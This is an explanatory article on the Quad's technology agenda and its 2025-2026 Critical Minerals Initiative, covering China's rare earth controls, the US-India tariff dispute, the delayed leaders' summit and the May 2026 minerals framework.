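# The Quad Critical Minerals Initiative and the Quad's technology agenda in Trump's second term

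## The Quad's technology work and the launch of the minerals initiative, to July 2025

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States that cooperates on maritime security, technology, infrastructure and disaster relief in the Indo-Pacific. In July 2025 the four governments added a joint effort on critical minerals, which are minerals that a government judges essential to its economy or defence and at risk of supply disruption. Many writers spell the name out as the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, but India's Ministry of External Affairs says in *Quad* (2026) that the formal name is just "Quad".

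### A grouping without a treaty

The four countries first worked together after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, when they coordinated relief. Their officials met as a group in the Philippines in May 2007 and did not meet again until November 2017, in Manila, during Donald Trump's first presidency. The foreign ministers began meeting in 2019. In March 2021 the US president and the three prime ministers held the first leaders' summit, by video. They held five more between then and September 2024.

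The Quad's ministers (2024) called it "a diplomatic network of four countries" in a statement for the twentieth anniversary of the tsunami response. It has no treaty, and *The Quad's Steady Resolve* (Lenhart and Tkacik, 2025) notes that it has no formal charter. It also has no standing military arm, though it is widely seen in Beijing as an attempt to counter Chinese influence, according to The Wire (2025), an Indian news site. In their first joint statement (White House, 2021), the leaders agreed that experts and senior officials would meet regularly and foreign ministers at least once a year. "Sherpas", the officials who prepare summits for their leaders, do much of the work between meetings.

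The Quad has no charter and therefore no voting rules, so it issues a text once all four governments can accept it. Sometimes the bargaining is visible in the wording. In May 2026, the ministers wrote of "the Middle East/West Asia". The Wire (2026) explained that this combined the term the United States and Australia prefer with the one India uses.

These texts record what the four governments intend but are not legally binding. The Quad also has no common budget to hold members to their promises. In the Quad's *The Wilmington Declaration* (2024), the leaders promised to seek money through their "respective budgetary processes", and even a US offer of $3.4 million for training telecoms officials depended on "working with Congress". Lenhart and Tkacik consider this looseness a strength because it lets the Quad take up new problems without much bureaucracy. It also makes old work easy to drop,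 since a government that has lost interest in a subject can press to leave it out of the next statement without having to repeal anything.

### The technology agenda that Trump inherited

The Quad's technology work began at the first leaders' summit in March 2021, when the leaders created a Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists the group's five tasks. The group was to write a statement of principles on how to design and use technology, coordinate technical standards, and encourage cooperation on telecoms networks, including a wider choice of equipment suppliers. It was also to follow trends in new fields such as biotechnology and hold talks on technology supply chains.

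The Quad's technology work began with documents. The four governments published their principles in September 2021, including a warning against using technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression", as The Hindu reported. In 2023 they added principles on technical standards and a security report on Open RAN, which is mobile network equipment with open interfaces that let an operator mix suppliers.

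By the Wilmington summit of September 2024, the last before Trump returned to office, some of this had become funded projects. The summit fact sheet, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2024), gives the amounts. In telecoms, the Quad had committed about $20 million to an Open RAN network in the Pacific state of Palau. The United States and Japan had pledged an initial $8 million for Open RAN trials and a training academy in the Philippines, and the United States planned to spend over $7 million more to expand the academy's work, partly in South Asia. The leaders also wanted to explore helping Tuvalu prepare for a national 5G network.

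The four governments offered at least $7.5 million for joint research on artificial intelligence (AI) in farming, under a programme called AI-ENGAGE, and $2 million for BioExplore, a project that would use AI to study living organisms. The leaders endorsed international efforts towards "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and wanted their countries' different AI governance frameworks to work together. Their standards officials had started two series of talks with outside experts, on topics including how to check that an AI system conforms to a standard.

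The leaders welcomed a memorandum of cooperation on a Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network, through which the four countries would work together on supply risks. The fact sheet gives no funding figure for it.

The telecoms, AI and biotechnology funding comes to about $45 million. That is very little for four countries that, according to their declaration, produce over a third of world output. It can pay for a pilot network or a round of research grants, but not for a refinery.

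Critical minerals were already on the agenda at Wilmington, mainly as part of clean energy. The leaders promised to strengthen mineral production, recycling and battery manufacturing. Australia was about to open a A$50 million programme for supply chains in solar panels, hydrogen equipment and batteries. Another item from the summit, a memorandum between the four countries' export credit agencies, would matter later. These agencies are public bodies that lend, guarantee or insure to support their country's trade and overseas projects. They had agreed to share information about projects and finance them.

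### Why minerals became urgent

Less than seven months after Wilmington, a Chinese licensing rule interrupted car production in other countries. Understanding how requires distinguishing mining, which takes ore out of the ground, from processing (also called refining), which turns the ore into purified metals or compounds that industry can use.

A country can own a large rare earth mine and still depend on others for every step after mining. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are needed for strong permanent magnets and electronics. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* describes how they are processed. A plant crushes and mills the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. Separating the mixed rare earths into individual oxides comes next and is the hard part. Other plants turn the oxides into metals and the metals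 into alloy powders, which magnet makers use as their starting material.

That someone is usually China. The table gives China's share of world output for four minerals. The figures for rare earths, graphite and cobalt come from *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), in which BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, summarises IEA data. The gallium figure comes from Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a survey for the US Geological Survey.

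| Mineral | Typical use | China's share of mining | China's share of processing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Permanent magnets, electronics | 59% (all rare earths) | 84% (magnet rare earths) | BOFIT |
| Gallium | Specialised chips, lasers, LEDs | No separate mining | 99% (primary gallium) | Schnebele |
| Graphite | Batteries | 80% (natural graphite) | 94% (battery-grade) | BOFIT |
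| Cobalt | Batteries | 8% or less | 76% | BOFIT |

China mines very little cobalt at home but refines three-quarters of the world's supply. For rare earths, China's share rises at each step of the supply chain, and it makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026). Two decades ago it made about half.

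There are no gallium mines. Producers recover the metal mostly as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, so a new supplier needs access to a plant that already handles bauxite or zinc. The United States imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, but chips made with gallium compounds go into telecoms equipment, high-performance computers and weapons, and Schnebele notes that many defence uses have no effective substitute.

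The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of rare earth refining fell from above 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, because new projects started in the United States and output rose in Malaysia. But refining became more concentrated over the same period for most other minerals in the IEA's analysis.

China had used this position before 2025. It put gallium under export controls in August 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for one year in November 2025. The measure behind the Quad's initiative came on 4 April 2025. According to the IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025), the Chinese commerce ministry and customs administration introduced an export licence requirement, effective immediately, for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium,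 terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, and some finished magnets.

Including magnets made the licensing rule much broader. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the most common strong magnets, was not among the seven restricted metals. But manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium so that these magnets keep working when hot, as in a car's motor, and any neodymium magnet containing either metal now needed a licence.

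The official purpose of China's rare earth controls was national security and non-proliferation. In Chinese state media, *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs* (Cheng and Ma, 2025) presented them as one of several countermeasures to Trump's latest tariffs.

Some carmakers outside China cut production or stopped it for a while before the flow of material recovered, even though the material was subject to a licence requirement, not a ban. Their difficulty was getting the magnets they needed to finish cars, much more than paying for them. The IEA estimates that rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value.

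### The two ministers' statements of 2025

The Quad's foreign ministers had by then met once under the new US administration, on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. It was Marco Rubio's first official meeting as Secretary of State, and he held it with his counterparts from Australia, India and Japan. In a two-paragraph statement (Quad, 2025), the ministers committed themselves to "maritime, economic, and technology security" and to reliable supply chains, but they named no project and did not mention minerals.

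They met again in Washington on 1 July, three months after the Chinese controls, and this time produced a full joint statement and a fact sheet. In the statement the ministers of the Quad (2025) announced an agenda of four areas:

- maritime and transnational security
- economic prosperity and security
- critical and emerging technology
- humanitarian assistance and emergency response

In the passage on minerals, the ministers said they were "deeply concerned about the abrupt constriction and future reliability of key supply chains", especially for critical minerals, and objected to "non-market policies and practices". They warned that relying on "any one country" for processing and refining minerals, and for goods made from them, exposes their industries to economic coercion, price manipulation and disrupted supply. The passage does not name China, but "any one country" is hard to read as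 anywhere else. The warning leaves out mining, which fits the pattern in the table.

The ministers then launched the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative, which they called "an ambitious expansion of our partnership". Only the fact sheet from the Quad (2025) gives any detail. The four governments would work on securing and diversifying supply chains, and would cooperate on recovering critical minerals from electronic waste and reprocessing them. They also looked forward to coordinating with private companies "to facilitate increased investments".

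Neither text gives a budget, target or timetable for any of this, or lists the minerals in question. The same fact sheet does give dates for other items: a ports conference in Mumbai in October 2025, a maritime training workshop before the end of the year, and a legal dialogue later that month. The Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes (2025) noted the lack of detail on the day. According to The Wire (2025), Rubio said that 30 or 40 companies from the four countries were meeting that same Tuesday to discuss cooperation on mineral supply. The first funding figure, of up to $20 billion, came with the framework of May 2026.

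The fact sheet lists the initiative under economic security. The technology section that follows has less detail than its Wilmington counterpart, and covers AI, semiconductors, technical standards, biotechnology and cybersecurity in half a sentence about "expanding our work". The ministers promised to apply the lessons of the Palau network and to continue the farming research. They did not mention the chip contingency network or the governance of AI.

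### What the new agenda left out

Climate change and Ukraine are the largest omissions. The leaders created a climate working group in 2021, alongside the one on technology. At Wilmington they gave climate and clean energy a separate section and expressed their "deepest concern" over the war in Ukraine. Every leaders' statement since May 2022 had mentioned Ukraine, according to The Wire's comparison of the texts. Neither subject appears in the two-paragraph statement of January 2025 or in any of the four texts that the ministers issued in May 2026.

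January's statement was so short that its omissions proved little. July's is better evidence because it runs to three pages and covers North Korea, Myanmar and a terrorist attack in Kashmir, yet does not mention Ukraine. The closest it comes is a complaint about unnamed countries "deepening military cooperation with North Korea", which the Associated Press took to mean Russia. The timing suggests that Washington drove the change, although the other three governments also signed the shorter texts. Minerals stayed on the agenda, but the ministers now treated them as a defence against coercion rather than as an ingredient of clean energy, as the leaders had.

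The officials at the meeting presented the narrower agenda as an improvement. Rubio wanted the Quad to be a "vehicle for action" and go beyond statements of intent. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, wrote that they had discussed how to make the Quad "more focused and impactful".

Several analysts agreed, at least in part. In January, The Strategist's *The Quad foreign ministers joint statement* (2025), from an Australian security think tank, had welcomed the statement's brevity and open talk of security. Australia's foreign ministry still described the Quad as "a diplomatic, not security, partnership", which made little sense for a group already cooperating on maritime security and cybersecurity. The article also read the omission of the customary tribute to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as an early sign that Washington would no longer wait for Southeast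 Asian governments to feel comfortable. That reading did not hold up well, since the tribute returned in July.

Lindsey Ford of the think tank ORF America gave the most mixed assessment in *The Quad Joint Statement* (Ford, 2025). She thought the four priorities made "ample sense", because the Quad had accumulated more working groups, on everything from space to counter-terrorism, than the four countries could manage well. But she objected that the statement left out Ukraine, Gaza, the UN Charter, human rights and equality for women, all of which had appeared in earlier statements, and argued that the Quad's influence rests partly on speaking as four large democracies. The ministers did call themselves "our four democracies" once, in the closing paragraph. Ford also doubted that the Quad could keep providing practical help to the region. The four countries had given about $30 million after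 the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, compared with well over $100 million for the Philippines after a comparable disaster in 2013, and the US aid agency that had carried out much of this work closed on the day the ministers met.

The sharpest complaint was about the absence of climate, which the political scientist Robert Mizo of the University of Delhi called a "glaring omission" in *The Emerging Quad 3.0* (2025), published by the news agency IPS. The Quad had adopted a package of climate measures in 2022, partly for island states that regard rising seas and storms as their main security threat. Mizo could not tell whether the package or the climate working group would continue, though the ministers had not announced an end to either.

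These critics and supporters mostly disagreed about how broad the agenda should be. In July 2025 there was no evidence yet on whether a shorter list would bring more results. Lenhart and Tkacik admired the new agenda but saw that the minerals initiative still needed a body to carry it out. They proposed a Quad task force that would concentrate on recycling electronic waste and building processing hubs in the region, with Southeast Asian and Pacific countries as partners. The launch documents did not provide for such a body.

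## US–India tariffs and the summit India did not host, August 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Quad foreign ministers said they looked forward to a leaders' summit "hosted by India later this year", which India expected to hold in New Delhi around November. By the end of the year, the US was charging tariffs of 50% on many Indian goods and no summit had been held. Trump did not meet the Australian, Indian and Japanese prime ministers as a group until 17 November 2026, in Manila.

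### The quarrel over a ceasefire

Relations had looked excellent in the spring of 2025. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited the White House in February, and India warmly received Vice President JD Vance in April. The trouble started in May, according to Dhume's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Marco Rubio Goes to India in Repair Mode*. India and Pakistan fought for four days that month, after a terrorist attack on tourists in Indian Kashmir, and Trump repeatedly took credit for ending the conflict.

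Modi's government would not confirm that Trump had played any role. India insists on dealing with Pakistan without outside involvement, and thanking a mediator would have undermined that position. Pakistan thanked Trump publicly and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump later praised Pakistan's military chief, Asim Munir, whom many Indians revile.

### The tariffs, step by step

The tariff dispute developed alongside this quarrel. The table gives the main extra US tariff on Indian goods at each stage, excluding exempt products and sector-specific tariffs. Rates up to early February 2026 come from two notes by the US law firm Thompson Hine (2025, 2026). Later rates come from two Indian newspaper reports, The Pioneer's *US slaps 10% tariff on goods imported from India* (2026) and The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026).

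| From | Reason for the change | Extra tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariff, baseline rate | 10% |
| 7 August 2025 | Reciprocal tariff, higher rate for India | 25% |
| 27 August 2025 | Penalty for buying Russian oil | 50% |
| 7 February 2026 | End of the Russian oil penalty | 25% |
| 24 February 2026 | Temporary tariff on all countries | 10% |
| 24 July 2026 | Forced-labour tariff | 10% |
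| Proposed 25 November 2026 | Excess manufacturing capacity | 25%, or 17% with a trade deal |

Trump presented the reciprocal tariffs as a remedy for US trade deficits, but he justified the oil penalty differently. In the White House order of 6 August 2025, *Addressing Threats to the United States*, he declared that India was importing Russian oil and that a 25% duty would help deal with the emergency created by Russia's actions in Ukraine. Dhume points out that Trump imposed no such duty on China, another large buyer of Russian oil. That makes it hard to see the penalty as oil policy alone.

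The two governments appeared to settle their dispute in February 2026. On 2 February, Trump announced that the reciprocal rate would fall from 25% to 18% (ThePrint, 2026). Four days later, the governments published a framework for an interim trade agreement, under which India would cut or remove its tariffs on all US industrial goods and many farm products (News On AIR, the Indian public broadcaster, 2026). Trump also ended the oil penalty, though his order allowed for its return if India "resumes" the imports (News Arena India, 2026).

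Thompson Hine found that the joint statement set no date for the 18% rate to take effect, and Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, pointed to customs instructions of 9 February that kept the 25% rate in effect. Later that month the Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, ruling that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose them. He replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on every country. India had negotiated an 18% rate but now faced the same 10% as other countries, so it was presumably in less of a hurry to make concessions.

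The temporary tariff could last only 150 days. To replace it, the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices it finds unreasonable and harmful to US commerce. In June the USTR proposed a 12.5% tariff on India for failing to ban imports made with forced labour. India adopted a ban on 14 July and got the lower rate of 10%, one of 17 economies out of 60 to do so, according to IANS's *India gets lower US tariff in forced labour action* (2026). A few days later, Mukherji (2026) reported in *Washington offers India a tariff olive branch* that the trade deal was still held up by US demands and Russian oil.

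On 25 November 2026, eight days after the Manila summit, the USTR announced its finding on another complaint, that 14 economies, including India, had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing that burdened US commerce (USTR, 2026). The proposed 25% tariff on India is the second-highest, after Vietnam's 35% (Dey, 2026, *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks*). Japan would pay 15%, including ordinary duties. A US official said the new tariffs would not be added to the forced-labour ones, so India faces 17% with a deal or 25% without one, both higher than the 10% it pays now.

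Some of the US complaints are in tension with the Quad's agenda. According to Dey's summary, the USTR objected to Indian schemes that pay manufacturers for extra sales, and cited factories able to make 154 gigawatts of solar modules for a domestic market of 53 gigawatts. It also criticised India's electronics industry for relying on Chinese chips and sub-assemblies. Yet the Quad wants more industry outside China, and the four governments had listed subsidies among the tools of their minerals framework in May.

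India's commerce ministry replied that the country "does not have structural excess capacity in any sector" and that any complaint belonged in the trade talks, according to Xinhua's *India rejects U.S. trade representative's structural excess capacity claims* (2026). Those talks resumed in New Delhi from 30 November to 2 December. India's foreign ministry said the agreement was at an advanced stage, and IANS's *India, US conclude fresh round of trade deal talks (Lead)* (2026) noted that Modi was expected in Florida later in December for the G20 summit. On 3 December the commerce ministry called the discussions "positive and forward-looking", according to Business Standard's *India, US hold positive, forward-looking discussions on trade pact* (2026). It announced no deal. The USTR will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and open hearings on 25 January before making a final decision.

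### What stopped the summit

Press reports, at first citing anonymous sources, blamed tariffs for the missing summit, but the officials who answered questions about it did not. On 30 August 2025, three days after the tariff rate reached 50%, the New York Times cited people familiar with Trump's schedule as saying that he had told Modi he would come to India for the summit but "no longer has plans" to do so. *Trump 'no longer has plans' to visit India for Quad Summit* (Singh, 2025) reported that neither government had commented officially. According to Dawn's *Trump scraps India visit for Quad summit amid deteriorating ties*, the Times dated the breakdown to a phone call between the two men on 17 June.

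Later reports were more definite but no better sourced. In May 2026 the Associated Press (2026) blamed the delay on strains between the two countries, "including disagreements over tariffs". A South China Morning Post article, republished by The Star as *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi*, said Trump had declined to travel without a trade deal. Neither report attributes its explanation to anyone.

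The timing makes it plausible that US–India tensions kept the summit from happening, but doesn't show how. The June phone call seems unlikely to have ended the plan by itself, since Rubio and his colleagues promised a summit in India two weeks later. The August tariffs are a more likely cause, but no summit followed in spring 2026 even though Trump had lifted the oil penalty that February, with a trade framework agreed. Either he wanted a finished deal first or something else was now preventing the summit.

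Modi also helped keep the two leaders apart. Hall, an academic fellow at the Australia India Institute, mentions reports that Modi refused Trump's calls for more than two months in the summer of 2025. In October Modi decided to join the East Asia Summit in Malaysia by video, which made another meeting with Trump that year unlikely, according to Mitra's *Another Modi-Trump Meet This Year Unlikely* (2025). The Malaysian prime minister said the reason was Diwali. Still, the two leaders reportedly spoke by phone eight times in 2025 and at least three more times by May 2026, according to StratNews Global's *Trump’s Silence Triggers Guessing Games Over Quad Relevance, Future*.

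### Iran, China and Trump's interest

In May 2026, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, gave the Iran war as a reason the summit had not taken place. The Wire reported her saying that a summit "obviously depends on the availability of leaders" and that Trump was "very deeply engaged" in the Middle East. The war is a reasonable explanation for that spring but not for 2025, because the strikes on Iran began only on 28 February 2026. It also did not stop Trump from travelling to China in mid-May to meet Xi Jinping, and StratNews Global observed that he could have stopped briefly in India on the way.

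That trip encouraged the view that Trump now cared more about his dealings with Beijing than about the Quad, which Beijing dislikes. Chellaney (2026), in *What's the purpose of the Quad?*, argued that Trump had moved from confronting China to "selectively accommodating it", leaving the Quad increasingly marginal to US strategy. Dhume says the most consequential cause of the rift, ahead of the tariffs, is Indian doubt about whether Washington still sees China as its main rival. On 30 May the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told a security conference in Singapore that US relations with China were better than they had been in many years. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, noted that he did not mention Taiwan.

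The evidence that China policy kept Trump away from India is circumstantial, though. In New Delhi, days after Trump's visit to Beijing, Rubio endorsed a tougher text on minerals than the July 2025 one, with a new complaint about "arbitrary export restrictions".

Trump may simply not have been very interested in the Quad. Dhume notes that it "barely merited a mention" in Trump's National Security Strategy. *Trump tariffs and warming India-China ties have silenced the Quad partnership*, published in The News Minute, suggested that the Quad's benefits for a domestic audience were not obvious to his administration, while India was preoccupied with its own position between the United States and China. In April 2026 Trump also said he was "not happy with Australia", the expected host of a later summit, complaining that it had not helped in the Strait of Hormuz. The Australian prime minister, Anthony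 Albanese, replied that Washington had made no formal request for a naval coalition there.

Trump's lack of interest fits both years better than the war or the China visit does. If he saw little value in the group, he had no strong reason to fly to a country he was quarrelling with over trade. Meeting in Manila was easier for him. He was already going to the region for the ASEAN and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings, as Albanese pointed out in IANS's *Quad leaders set for Manila meeting today* (2026), and he could meet Modi there without a visit to India or a signed trade deal.

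### From "later this year" to no date

Officials gradually became less definite about the summit. In February 2026 India's foreign minister, Jaishankar, still insisted that it was "not cancelled", according to The Week's *QUAD summit 'not cancelled', says EAM S. Jaishankar* (2026). The Quad's foreign ministers had planned to hold their 2026 meeting in Australia but moved it to New Delhi. Until then, India had hosted no high-level Quad meetings since taking the chair in 2024, according to The Wire.

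On 26 May the four ministers wrote that they looked forward to "the convening of the Quad Leaders' Summit". The *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), published by Australia's foreign minister, gives no host or date for the summit or for the next ministers' meeting. A Japanese spokesman said there was no date yet for the summit, and Rubio said officials were working towards holding one later in the year.

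It was unclear which country was due to host. StratNews Global described Australia as the chair for 2026 and expected a summit in Queensland, but the senior Indian diplomat Nagaraj Naidu told reporters that India "continues to remain the chair". Naidu also declined to rule out a summit on the margins of a larger gathering, and the leaders eventually met that way.

### Was the Quad fading?

Up to September 2024, the Quad's leaders had never gone more than 16 months without meeting, according to dates published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. They then did not meet for almost 26 months. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Quad "either dead or on life support". Derek Grossman of the University of Southern California warned in Foreign Policy that the group would sink into "geopolitical insignificance" and might end if Trump skipped the next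 summit, DW reported in May 2026.

The foreign ministers kept meeting, although almost eleven months passed between their July 2025 and May 2026 meetings. They met again in Manila later in 2026 and in Atlanta on 31 October. Modi counted five such meetings since January 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Modi Highlights Quad Cooperation Agenda at Manila Summit* (2026). Three of the five were in 2026, more than in any earlier year.

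The trade dispute did not stop India from working with the other three Quad members on several projects below ministerial level, even while the tariff stood at 50%. In October, India hosted the promised conference for a new ports partnership. The first field exercise of the Quad's disaster logistics network, which the ministers had also planned for 2025, took place in December as part of Operation Christmas Drop, an annual US-led airdrop of supplies to Pacific islands. It was meant to practise sharing aircraft and other transport after a natural disaster. The Quad's counterterrorism working group also met, and officials held a disaster-response exercise in Honolulu.

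However, much of what officials did in late 2025 carried out decisions made before Trump's return. The leaders had announced both the ports partnership and the logistics network at Wilmington in 2024. By contrast, none of the documents that India's foreign ministry lists between the two ministers' meetings concerns minerals or technology. Some work may have happened privately, but there is little public evidence of progress on the new minerals initiative in those months.

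In May 2026 the ministers agreed, without waiting for a leaders' summit, to develop port infrastructure in Fiji, the Quad's first joint infrastructure project. They also launched schemes for maritime surveillance and energy security, along with the minerals framework. The German Marshall Fund's *The Quad Is Back* (2026) described this as tangible progress despite the missing summit and the friction between Washington and New Delhi. *Don't Count the Quad Out* (2026), a Foreign Policy essay reposted by QOSHE, went further, arguing that a Quad stripped of its "pomp and pretense" is more narrowly focused and therefore more credible. Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, argued that the summit had become an obstruction and that ministers and working groups do the important work.

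That last argument goes too far. Working groups can run an exercise and ministers can announce a framework without the president, but a US commitment to pay for mines and refineries over many years is safer if the president cares about it. The Stimson Center was more cautious, seeing broad continuity in US engagement on a narrower agenda, but it thought this would depend partly on whether Washington could sustain its political attention while the Middle East and China competed for it. Grossman's condition for the Quad's demise was not met, because Trump appeared in Manila. Dasgupta (2026), in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*, judged that Trump's appearance had "somewhat" eased concerns about the group's momentum.

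## The minerals framework of May 2026 and its results so far

The four foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026 and gave the minerals initiative a short framework and a figure of "up to $20 billion". Between then and the Manila summit in November, the only specific sum announced for the initiative was $10 million, from the United States.

### China's controls after April 2025

In October 2025, three months after the initiative's launch, China announced export licensing rules for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended those rules for a year but kept the April controls.

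Japan then had its own dispute with Beijing. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for using force. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, if they were meant for military purposes. *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that China halted shipments of some minerals used in aerospace, defence and chipmaking.

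In New Delhi, Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, was the only one of the four ministers to raise mineral export restrictions in his public remarks, according to The Wire. The Reuters report *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) describes Japan as "extremely critical" of Beijing over these restrictions. Unlike China's April 2025 controls, which applied to every country, its later ban targeted only Japan.

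### What the four governments agreed

The full text, in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026), has one part each on investment, regulation and recycling.

Under the first part, the governments intend to look for projects with a "Quad nexus" that fill gaps in the supply chain. A project can qualify if it is in a Quad country, is operated by a company based in one, or supplies Quad markets, and the text offers these criteria only as examples. Read literally, the text could cover even a Chinese-owned refinery in Indonesia if it sold to Japan. This breadth lets the Quad support plants in Southeast Asia, but it also makes it easy to count projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

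The governments can then support a project in several ways. Suppose a company wants to build a rare earth separation plant for $500 million. It needs most of the money years before it has anything to sell, and banks are wary of lending it. The main tools in the framework each remove a different part of the risk:

- **Loans.** A public lender can offer money for longer, or more cheaply, than a bank would. The company still has to repay it if prices fall.
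- **Guarantees.** The government promises to repay the bank if the company cannot, so the bank charges less interest. This costs the government nothing unless the project fails.
- **Equity.** The government buys a share of the company. There is no debt to repay, and the government shares in the losses as well as the profits.
- **Offtake agreements.** A buyer commits in advance to purchase the output, which the company can show to its bank. If the contract follows the market price, the company has a customer but no protection against a fall in price.

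Under the second part, on regulation, the governments would share ways of approving mines and plants faster. They would also strengthen their powers to review deals that threaten national security, such as a foreign rival's purchase of a mine, and cooperate on geological mapping. This part also contains the most ambitious idea in the document, coordinated action on prices, but the governments promise only to consider whether it is feasible.

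The third part covers recovering minerals from electronic waste and scrap. The governments would encourage investment in collection networks and recycling plants, and explore simpler procedures for shipping scrap between their countries. Simplifying these shipments is difficult because the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, generally bars its members from trading such waste with non-members without a separate agreement. India is a member, but the United States is not.

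Almost everything in the text is something the partners "intend" or "aim" to do, and the word "appropriate" appears six times as a qualifier. *International Collabs Strengthen Domestic Critical Minerals Efforts* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a similar criticism of US technology deals with Japan, South Korea, Britain and Sweden, calling them "effectively toothless" because they are not binding and commit no funds. It supports the STRATA Act, a bill in Congress that would create a minerals partnership programme in the State Department under a Senate-confirmed director. That would at least make one official answerable for results, which the Quad framework does not do.

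### Where the $20 billion comes from

Under the framework, the four governments plan to raise the $20 billion from public and private sources, and they count "new and existing efforts" towards it. They set no minimum or deadline, and did not say how much each country or private investors would provide. A $100 million guarantee that a government never has to pay could count as much towards the total as a $100 million grant.

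Naidu, the Indian diplomat, told reporters that the figure reflected "what each Quad partner was actually doing in that particular domain". The Stimson Center called it a target rather than committed funding, and the text is consistent with both descriptions.

Existing programmes could account for much of the Quad's figure. India's National Critical Mineral Mission, which runs to 2031, has a budget of 16,300 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), with another 18,000 crore expected from state-owned companies, according to IANS's *Why Quad must back India in setting up industrial base* (2026). Together these come to somewhat under $4 billion. In October 2025 Trump and Albanese signed a minerals agreement that their governments said covered a pipeline of projects worth $8.5 billion. The Indian and US-Australian sums total about $12 billion, or three-fifths of the Quad's figure, excluding Japanese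 and other US spending. The four governments have not published what they counted, so this shows only that they could reach most of the total without new money.

The United States has separate minerals agreements with all three Quad partners. It signed one with Japan in October 2025, eight days after signing one with Australia, and Hilotin reports that it signed another with India in May 2026. The bilateral work has continued alongside the Quad's. US and Japanese officials discussed minerals in Tokyo on 12 October and, according to IANS's *US, Japan seek closer Quad coordination* (2026), also sought closer work with India.

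A gallium plant in Western Australia shows how hard it is to tell what the Quad itself adds. The aluminium company Alcoa is developing the plant with Japanese partners at an existing bauxite refinery, and the US, Australian and Japanese governments agreed to support it. The plant would easily pass the nexus test, and it addresses one of China's most complete monopolies. But the governments announced their support in October 2025, as part of the US–Australia agreement, seven months before the framework existed.

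No minerals project has yet been publicly credited to the Quad. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) from the New Delhi meeting lists Quad work on a port in Fiji and a mobile network in Palau, but names no mine, refinery or recycling plant. The joint text from Manila names none either.

### What a price floor costs

Cheap finance does not help much if the price of the product collapses after the plant opens. China accounts for such a large share of output that extra Chinese supply can push prices below what a new competitor needs to survive, whether or not anyone intends it. Many investors stay away because of this risk.

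The framework mentions two possible remedies. One is a "high standards marketplace" for trading minerals produced under agreed conditions, presumably at higher prices. The other is "price mechanisms", including a price floor. The text does not describe how either would work, but the United States already has its own price floor.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, a magnet material, for ten years. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. If it is higher, the government receives 30% of the excess once the company's new magnet plant is running. The table shows the effect at four market prices.

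| Market price per kg | Payment per kg | Payment on 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Government pays $50 | $50 million |
| $90 | Government pays $20 | $20 million |
| $110 | None | None |
| $130 | MP pays $6 | $6 million |

The market price was around $60 when the two sides signed. At that price, if MP produces the roughly 6,000 tonnes a year it hopes to, the government would owe this one company $300 million a year for one product. The same deal included a $400 million purchase of MP's shares and guaranteed buyers for all the magnets from the new plant, so the Pentagon did not expect a price floor alone to be enough.

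A government can also put the cost on importers by charging a tariff that raises the price of cheap foreign minerals to a set minimum. This saves public money, but manufacturers then pay more for their materials than competitors in countries without the tariff. That is why there is interest in coordination. If all four Quad countries set the same minimum, their manufacturers would not be undercut by one another, though they would still face competitors in China and elsewhere.

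### Atlanta, Tokyo and Manila

The Wire reported that the next step after the May meeting in New Delhi would be a working-level meeting led by India's Ministry of Mines. The Quad's sherpas met in New Delhi on 3 September to take the May decisions forward, according to the *Press Release on Quad Sherpas' Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The first money came on 31 October, when the ministers met in Atlanta. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reports that they welcomed a US commitment of $10 million for facilities in India and ASEAN countries that recover critical minerals from waste. That is 0.05% of $20 billion. It might pay for equipment or a pilot plant, but it will not build much across India and several Southeast Asian countries. Rubio nevertheless wrote that the Quad had made "real progress" and listed securing critical minerals among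 the results (IANS, *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta*, 2026).

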